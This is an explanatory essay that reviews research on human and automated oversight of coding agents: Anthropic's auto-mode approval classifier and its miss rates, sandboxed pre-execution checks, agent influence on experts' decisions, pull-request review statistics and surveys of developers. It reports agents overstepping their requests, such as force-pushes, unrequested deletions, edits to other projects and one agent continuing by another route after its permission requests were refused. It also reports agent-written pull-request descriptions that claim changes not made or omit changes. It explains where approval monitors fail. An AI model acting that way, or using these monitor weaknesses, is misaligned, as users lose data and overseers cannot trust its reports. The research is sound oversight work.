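The classifier now approves actions in the person's place, so its errors matter as much as the person's did. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. It removed the output because it can include text from web pages and files that contain planted instructions.

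The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on the 10,000 ordinary tool calls and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had understood the goal but gone further than the user would have approved. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, and others were discovered afterwards.

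| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. These actions account for more than half of the final misses. Anthropic accepted this because people would not tolerate a system that blocked one ordinary action in twelve.

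The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that the employee or a later check noticed, so it excludes any overeager action whose damage went undetected.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning the code's shared history, and the agent might then overwrite that history with a force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

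Whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push depends on what the user meant, which is unclear from the words alone. In such cases, the classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This rule is sensible for destructive actions, but the classifier must still judge what the user's words already cover.

Other tests gave lower miss rates. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The tests used different material, so the figures don't form a trend, but they suggest that the classifier does better with actions that are bad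 in themselves than with actions that are bad only because nobody asked for them.

Anthropic's August post reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. Its earlier post says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Both could be true, because the August comparison was with people as they usually behave. No one has measured how many of the 52 overeager actions a careful reviewer would miss.

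The classifier also doesn't replace reading the code. In auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because people can review those edits later. The coffee company's agent could therefore write the faulty deletion rule unchecked. When the agent tried to run the script, the classifier would compare it with the manager's messages. The manager asked for inactive accounts to be deleted, and the script appears to do that.

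### The same command in two workspaces

Even a careful reader of an approval prompt may have too little information to judge the action. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `make clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace it deletes a folder of build files, which the next command recreates, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. The request and the command are identical in both workspaces, so a reviewer who reads only those has to give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one.

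Wu and colleagues made 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" that differs only in the tool's contents, which do no damage. A good approver should block the command in the dangerous task and allow it in the twin.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on these tasks with a different company's model as the classifier, so the results tell us more about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. In one, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, and auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. The requests in these tasks were clear and the danger came from the tools, whereas an earlier stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, used requests with an ambiguous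 target or scope.

Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter check, in which another model read the whole conversation and approved or blocked each command. Harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but the model also blocked the command in 61.8% of the matching safe tasks.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it tried to open. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. In the migration task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

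| What the approving model had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the approver remained so uncertain that it still blocked six in ten harmless commands. People would soon turn off a system that blocked that many.

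The timing of the check also mattered. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, let the agent run the command, then showed it a summary of the changes and left it to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. Of the 36 runs in which the agent never undid anything, 33 ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the tests with hidden tools, which gives Caper an advantage in those tests. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the gap was smaller. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to get around it, for example with a tool that does nothing harmful on its first run.

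Caper also can't undo anything outside the sandbox, which is why it cuts off the network. This would be a serious limitation for the coffee company. If its customer database is on another machine, as such databases often are, the report would probably show only that the script had tried to connect to it.

Wu and colleagues tested models, not people, but a person reading a permission prompt sees the same text and would have to open the Makefile to learn more. A report of the effects could spare them that step. They would still have to decide whether the effects were wanted, since deleting the same folder may be right for one request and disastrous for another.

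### When the agent has a preference

In the cases so far, a good reviewer could in principle have recognised the wrong action, but many of an agent's choices are not wrong in that sense. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in the trial behind that post, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

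In a controlled test, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data and recommend a policy. The data concerned a fictional advice programme for farms, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax. The analysts had to make four decisions about the method, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for its option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a side.

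The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. Some had stated a preference before the agent made its case. When the agent argued for the other option, 60% of these preferences changed, compared with 6% when the agent agreed.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme to all farms when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it favoured the alternative. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the choices between continuing the programme and ending it, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

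Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error. Some analysts may have weighed its argument and found it good. The effect could be weaker in normal use, because an ordinary coding agent may not deliberately argue for its option as this one did. It could be stronger if the agent never mentions an alternative.

The analysts' own accounts showed little of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory is not the main explanation.

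This makes it harder to treat a person's approval of a plan as evidence of what they wanted. Suppose the coffee company's agent had asked whether "inactive" should mean no login or no payment, and recommended logins because that data was easier to reach. The manager might have agreed and later given the same reason for the choice. A colleague who asked the manager what the company wanted would then hear the agent's reason, with no way of knowing where it came from.

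## What pull request records show about review of agents' code

GitHub records who submitted each pull request, who commented, who approved it and when it merged. Companies and open-source projects have many millions of these records, some from before coding agents existed, so researchers can see how review at work has changed. The records also show how long a change waited and whether anyone asked for corrections, while a log of permission prompts holds little more than a yes or no for each action.

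### Review at 655 firms

The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that has not been peer reviewed. Its November 2026 version, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 445 million records of work by 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from the start of 2021 to August 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. They include GitHub activity and tickets from Jira, a program in which teams list pieces of work and mark them as resolved. Jellyfish calls Chen and Stratton its collaborators and has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need such measurements.

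For an earlier version of their paper, Chen and Stratton worked out when each firm began using AI by combining direct measurements of AI use with an analysis of GitHub activity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. They dated the adoption of assistants, which complete code that a person is mostly writing, separately from the adoption of agents, which write and submit code from an instruction. They then compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change at firms that adopted at other times. If review took four days longer at a firm after it adopted agents, and one day longer over the same months at firms that had not, they would attribute three days of the increase to the agents.

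The method assumes that, without agents, review times at both groups of firms would have changed by the same amount. It also requires firms that have not yet adopted agents. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms had agents by March 2026, when the earlier version's data end, so few were left for comparison in the latest months.

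The table gives the estimated effects of adopting agents, from Infobae for the earlier version and Woodruff for the later one.

| | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved tickets | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

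In the earlier version, the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. In the later version, changes waited 59.9% longer for review to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. These estimates cover all of a firm's pull requests, including those people wrote, so a human programmer's change may be waiting behind an agent's.

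Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without proper review, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks pull requests have risen faster than resolved tickets because reviewers are sending bad work back. The rise in requested corrections fits this explanation, but developers may also be splitting each ticket over more pull requests or doing work that has no ticket. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found a similar gap. Commits rose by 180% as successive AI tools arrived, up to autonomous agents, but software releases rose by only 30%. Neither result shows how much of the gap is due to reviewers stopping code.

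Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff notes that they had no data on outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. A resolved ticket is also weak evidence that someone got what they wanted. The coffee company's manager would have marked the ticket resolved when the deletion job merged, before it had deleted any loyal subscribers.

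People already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. Such a reviewer might know about the service accounts in the website example, but wouldn't necessarily know that the owner only wanted a shorter mailing list.

### One company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company in detail. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of when each developer used AI.

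At the company studied, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests a month in April 2026 as in early 2025, up from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times, to AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

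| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. But for that to explain a fall from 39% to 21%, the company's programmers would have had to become much better at avoiding mistakes, and their pull requests were also getting longer.

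This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding of more comments per pull request, because the average can rise while the share of pull requests with any comment falls. Suppose four of ten pull requests get two comments each, and a year later two of ten get six each. The average has risen from 0.8 to 1.2 comments, which makes review look more thorough, but the share with any comment has halved. Something like this may have happened at He and colleagues' company, where the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests also rose after the target was set.

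Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Before that, the slowdown mainly affected AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of review and were no less likely to be reviewed. The fall in human review therefore seems to have affected both AI-written and human-written code at the company.

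### Why a flat revert rate proves little

At this company, He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. One might expect more reverts if reviewers were letting more bad code through. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which they call essentially flat. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and outages don't show up as reverts.

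A revert is itself a pull request, so developers can revert more changes while the share of pull requests that are reverts falls. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 reverts per developer had risen by 40% and all pull requests per developer by 80%, which lowered the share of reverts by about a fifth.

The share also counts pull requests that undo earlier changes, so it doesn't show which pull requests people later undid. In the researchers' model, a pull request labelled as AI-written was about six percentage points less likely to be a revert. That could just mean that developers don't ask agents to undo changes, and it isn't evidence that AI-written changes survive longer.

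Developers can also repair a change without reverting it. Suppose the website's deletion job removes the 40 service accounts and the nightly backups stop. Whoever runs the backups might notice three weeks later, restore the accounts, and submit a pull request that exempts them from the job. GitHub would record a bug fix and no revert. He et al. looked for bug fixes that followed AI-written changes and found no excess, but they counted only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within 14 days. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Without data from the company's ticket system, they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

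A misunderstanding of intent is even less likely to end in a revert. The owner who only wanted a shorter mailing list might see that former users still get the newsletter, and ask the agent to remove them from the mailing service too. A researcher would probably classify the resulting pull request as a new feature. The users whose 2,000 accounts were deleted may never report the loss, because they had stopped visiting.

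### Pull requests that nobody reviews

Studies of public repositories differ widely on how often people skip review altogether. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI agent closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of these came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved their contributions faster and with less scrutiny than core members' contributions. The pattern was reversed for code written by people alone.

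*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calls merging without review a minority behaviour. In every month, the median project merged close to 0% of its pull requests without review, whether agents or people had written them. This result and the one in *On Autopilot?* can both be right, because *On Autopilot?* counts pull requests across all projects, while *3100 Opinions* first calculates a rate for each project. If one busy project merges 900 agent pull requests without review and nine small projects each merge ten after review, 91% of the pull requests went unreviewed, but the median project reviewed all of its own. Closing a pull request without review also does not always put unread code into use, because someone may have rejected or abandoned it.

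Some projects seem to decide what to review by how risky it looks. Among projects that do merge without review, *3100 Opinions* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not alter what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Reviewing tests less often makes some sense because a bad test doesn't directly harm users, but later reviewers will rely on those tests when they see that a change has passed, and may not know that nobody read them.

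A few very active people can also distort the totals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests had traces of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without these traces, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

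The same study found the least review among "fleet operators", its term for the contributors whose work shows the strongest signs of automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout. The rate was already only about 50% before agents were in use, so some fleet operators may have often merged their own work even then and now have more of it to merge. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which the researchers cautiously interpret as a sign of declining attention.

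Researchers also disagree on whether agents' pull requests merge faster or slower than people's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the pull requests of all five agents merged faster on average than people's, although those of four agents drew more comments. The study suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. But a study by He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer and found that the AI-written ones merged more slowly. Faster merges in the public records may mostly reflect which tasks people give to agents, or how often the person who ran the agent can merge the result without waiting for anyone else.

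The most dramatic figures come from companies that sell products meant to fix review problems. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others did, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. At the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, but at weaker organisations only 37% of agents' pull requests merged in that time. One reason given is that nobody clearly owns a change that an agent submits by itself. LinearB is promoting a new product that gives agents information about code ownership and risk, so it gains if customers believe code review is a problem. The delay may well be real, but the factor of five is hard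 to interpret without knowing which pull requests LinearB compared. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, adds that much of the alarming evidence comes from large companies and overwhelmed open-source maintainers, and does not apply to someone writing a small program alone.

### Descriptions that do not match the change

A reviewer usually reads the description of a pull request before the diff, and agents write their own descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often the two disagree. They took 23,247 pull requests by five agents from public projects with more than 100 stars (a sign of popularity on GitHub), and gave each one a similarity score:

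*s* = 0.3*a* + 0.4*f* + 0.3*t*

Here *a* measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, *f* measures whether the kinds of file it mentions are among those changed, and *t* measures whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Each ranges from 0 to 1. For example, a description that claims new tests would score lower on *f* if the agent changed no test files. The researchers counted an overall score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch. They chose this threshold by comparing scores with their own judgements of 600 pull requests.

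By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, had a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent. The true overall rate is probably higher. Gong and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that people judged 42 of the 600 pull requests clearly misaligned, and that the score flagged only 23 of those and wrongly flagged eight others.

Two of the researchers classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly misaligned with the code. Of these descriptions, 45.4% listed changes that were not in the code, which the researchers call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text.

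Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the rest. Gong and colleagues link the difference to reviewers' trust, but part of it may be because agents opened some of the mismatched pull requests and never finished them. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these pull requests were evidently unfinished. Projects accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests, and reviewers can reject an empty change without losing trust in the agent. The mismatched pull requests also received fewer comments than the others, whereas suspicious reviewers might have asked more questions.

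The mismatched pull requests that did merge took 3.5 times as long as the rest, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. Only 115 of them merged, so a few very slow ones can change the average a lot. The paper's breakdowns by agent and by task include only 112 of them, and the averages from those breakdowns work out to about 34 hours for mismatched pull requests and 13 for the rest, a ratio of 2.7. The three missing pull requests must have waited about five weeks on average. The association remains after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the 3.5 ratio depends heavily on those three pull requests. It also measures waiting time, so the paper's estimate that each mismatch wastes about 40 hours does not mean 40 hours of anyone's work.

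The two main kinds of mismatch carry different risks for a reviewer who reads the description first. A phantom change is fairly easy to catch by searching the diff for what the agent claims to have done, but an omission is harder to catch. Suppose an agent describes a change to the website's job as "fix the date comparison" but also removes the line that exempts service accounts. The reviewer checks the comparison, finds it correct, and has no particular reason to wonder about the other line. A busy reviewer could also rely on the description instead of the code, as most of the students in Zi and colleagues' study seem to have done at least once.

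Even a perfect match would not show that anyone wanted the change, because Gong and colleagues' score compares the description only with the code.

### What a merge records

Many of these studies use merging as a measure of success, since it is easy to count. But a person who merges a change decides with the information they have, and another person might decide differently. The maintainers in METR's experiment, for instance, turned down many human patches that their projects had merged. At some companies a merge may not involve a person's decision, because an automated reviewer can approve the change.

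Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Maintainers may close a sound pull request because somebody else has already fixed the problem or because they no longer want the feature. An agent's pull requests may be merged often because it writes good code, or because the people using it give it easy tasks and approve their own changes.

Chen and Stratton's model gives companies a reason to speed up review. According to Woodruff, software output in the model rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. He points out that managers could get faster approvals by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by letting one AI model approve another's work. Both would reduce the time to approval, but a person would still understand the change only in the first case.

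The records have the same gap for a single review. Suppose the manager's colleague at the coffee company opens the deletion job and approves it twenty minutes later without a comment. She may have spent the time considering whether subscribers on automatic renewal ever log in, or she may have checked the date comparison and then answered her email. GitHub would store the same approval either way, so researchers who want to know what reviewers were looking for have to ask them.

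## What developers say they check

A survey can record what reviewers were trying to check, which GitHub does not store, as well as why they skip checks and when they feel unable to judge the code. But reviewers can't report faults they didn't notice, so even honest answers can't be used to calculate what share of faults they miss.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited 124 of them through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About 64% lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. The researchers offered $6 for a valid response and received 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because the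 20-to-30-minute questionnaire had been completed in under 13 minutes.

Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about insecure generated code (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). When asked about the past month or their last typical month of work, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action "without close review". For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

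Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. These groups are too small to rule out that careful code reviewers are noticeably more careful about actions. The "at least one" measure is also crude, because it counts approving web searches without close review the same as approving destructive commands. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without close review.

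Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavier use of agents could produce this pattern even if hearing of an incident and approving without close review are not directly linked. Suppose 80 of 100 heavy users have heard of an incident, and 75% approve without close review whether or not they have heard of one. Suppose also that 40 of 100 light users have heard of an incident, and 40% approve without close review, again regardless. Across both groups, 63% of those who have heard of an incident approve without close review, compared with 49% of those who haven't.

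Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited. Before the adjustment, people aware of an incident had about 3.0 times the odds of approving loosely, and after it they had 2.8 times the odds. Heavier use, as the survey measured it, therefore explains little of the gap. It may explain more than this suggests, because the survey didn't ask how many permission prompts people answered, and two daily users could answer five a day or five hundred. The results also don't show that hearing about an incident makes people careless. The cause could run the other way, since the question counted practices such as passwords written into generated code, and someone who approves things freely may have learned about those from their own project.

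When asked why they interrupt agents, 65% of the same respondents chose an agent that had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond the request. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Developers evidently watch for departures from what they wanted, but these answers cover only the departures they noticed. The coffee company's manager saw nothing wrong with a job that deletes "inactive" accounts, and so would have had no misunderstanding to report.

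### How people say they decide on a permission request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and used the interviews to write a survey, which 115 people completed. They recruited respondents through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social media, and just over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, went on to the questions about it.

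Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some said they look mainly at one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups overlap.

How careful developers say they are depends on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. On one question a third said they had become less careful over time, while on another a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. Both pairs of answers could be sincere, since a person may pay attention to permissions in general and still skim most of the prompts. Neither the 70.1% nor the 48% conflicts with the 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers, because someone can read a command carefully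 and not see the danger in it.

Developers say they look harder at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%). They relax when the agent works in an isolated environment or can reach only certain files. One interviewee said that checking everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a three-hour deadline he would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

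Many people also ask whether the action fits the task, and 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't. This is a limited check against intent. It would stop an agent from reading someone's email while fixing a date format, but not from running `python purge_accounts.py`, because that command fits the coffee company's task.

Several interviewees had seen agents stay within their permissions and still do more than anyone wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and he couldn't tell whether it respected his refusals. A developer who clicks "deny" may be refusing one action or the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people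 specify which.

The interviews also cast doubt on people's claims to understand the agent. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what it was doing, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The samples were different, and survey respondents only had to tick a box, while interviewees had to talk about the agent for half an hour. People may claim to understand less once they have to explain, as in the sewing machine experiments that Spinellis cites.

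### What reviewers want from an AI-written pull request

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. The researchers gathered 3,873 public email addresses, some from people who had reviewed agents' pull requests and the rest from established open-source projects, and also posted the survey on LinkedIn. They received only 261 responses in two months, so participants may have held stronger views than those who ignored the invitation. Of the participants, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests.

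The table gives the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval if one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
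| Stop reviewing if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a clear statement of intent and constraints up front | 70.3% | 47.7% |

For difficult logic, 65.0% of reviewers said they run or inspect the tests on an AI pull request, compared with 52.1% for a person's. But they are less willing to rely on tests when deciding whether to approve an AI's change. Several said that generated tests can be superficial or can repeat the code's own mistake, as happened with the two tests in the coffee company's job. It is sensible to expect reviewers to reason through the critical cases themselves, but a reviewer who has never heard of service accounts won't think to include them.

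Reviewers' answers about intent are more worrying. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. Understanding the intent from the description came first on average for people's pull requests but fourth for AI ones, behind reasoning about the logic, checking tests and looking at the surrounding code. This partly makes sense, because an agent often writes the description and may get it wrong. The person who prompted the agent is a better source, but only 50.0% of respondents would ask that person to clarify difficult logic, compared with 70.9% who would ask a human author. One respondent wrote that with AI code "there's no author intent to appeal to", but there is usually still a person who wanted something, even if that person may be unable to explain the code.

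The survey's design may have exaggerated the differences. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first, and respondents knew that the study was about the comparison. Someone who has just described how they review a colleague's work may feel that their answer about AI code should differ. Even so, about half gave the same reason for approving in both cases. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions. The experiment doesn't refute the survey, because accepting one revision is a narrower task than reviewing a pull request, but it suggests that people who say they are stricter with AI code may not always act that way.

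### Who pays for the review, and who answers for the code

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers on cost and accountability. Its sample and recruitment figures exactly match the other paper's, so it almost certainly reports the same survey and is not independent confirmation.

Respondents imagined that a change had passed its automated checks and said how likely they were to accept it without further explanation. For low-risk cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. For refactoring that should not alter what the program does, the figures were 52% and 20%. Tests are weak evidence that nothing else changed, because they check only the behaviour somebody thought to test. For security-sensitive code, the figures were only 8% and 5%. The question about AI changes asked specifically about *human* explanation and always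 came second, so the researchers treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

Most respondents (78%) said they had more pull requests to review since AI-generated ones became common. The unequal effort bothered many of them. One wrote that the arrangement feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Among 128 usable answers about effort, 57% said reviewers give more time and teaching to people who have visibly put in work. For changes that looked like raw model output, 45% described a review closer to an audit. A smaller group (17%) thought that only the quality of the code and whether someone takes responsibility for it should matter, however it was produced.

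In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues report that 34% of respondents put a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" among the most useful things to receive up front with an AI pull request, twice the share who did so for a human-written one. Respondents were no more likely to choose a named maintenance owner for AI changes than for human ones. The researchers conclude that respondents want evidence that a person has accepted responsibility, which a name alone doesn't provide.

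Such a statement establishes who is responsible if the work goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the work is right. An agent can write the statement as easily as the rest of the description, and the coffee company's manager could sign it in good faith without knowing that anyone had chosen between two columns. Respondents seem aware that written assurances now take little effort to produce. Rahman and colleagues report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that, when judging a newcomer's AI pull request, 82% gave a lot of weight to how the person responded to initial feedback, but only 23% did so for an active GitHub profile. A conversation about the change is harder to fake, and it lets the reviewer ask what the change is for.

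Respondents made 171 usable suggestions for team rules, and a third of these would require evidence suited to the type of change, such as a trial run and a plan for undoing any damage when the change affects a database. Unlike a statement of ownership, a trial run of the website's deletion job would produce a list that the reviewer could show to the owner, who knows what the job is for, and to whoever runs the backups.

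### Should people review the specification instead?

Practitioners disagree about whether people should still read the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that some would have people review the specification and leave the code to automated checks, while others would keep reading the code line by line.

The best argument for reviewing the specification instead of the code is that people already fail to read the code carefully and are needed more elsewhere. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, and half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. If reviewers often don't read the code carefully, they might do better to spend the time checking whether the specification matches what the person wanted, which no machine can determine.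 The website's owner, for instance, would spot the unwanted deletions sooner in a one-line specification than in the Python.

This plan needs a reliable way to check that the code matches the specification. A test suite may not be reliable enough, since in the benchmark audits about a fifth of the patches that had passed one set of tests failed a stricter set. Another AI model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

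The best argument for reading every line is that a specification describes what should happen and can't list everything that should be left alone. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked. A diff shows every changed line, including changes nobody thought to forbid. If an agent removes the exemption for service accounts without mentioning it, the diff still shows the deleted line. Reading every line also means somebody understands the code when it breaks, and 46% of the respondents worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

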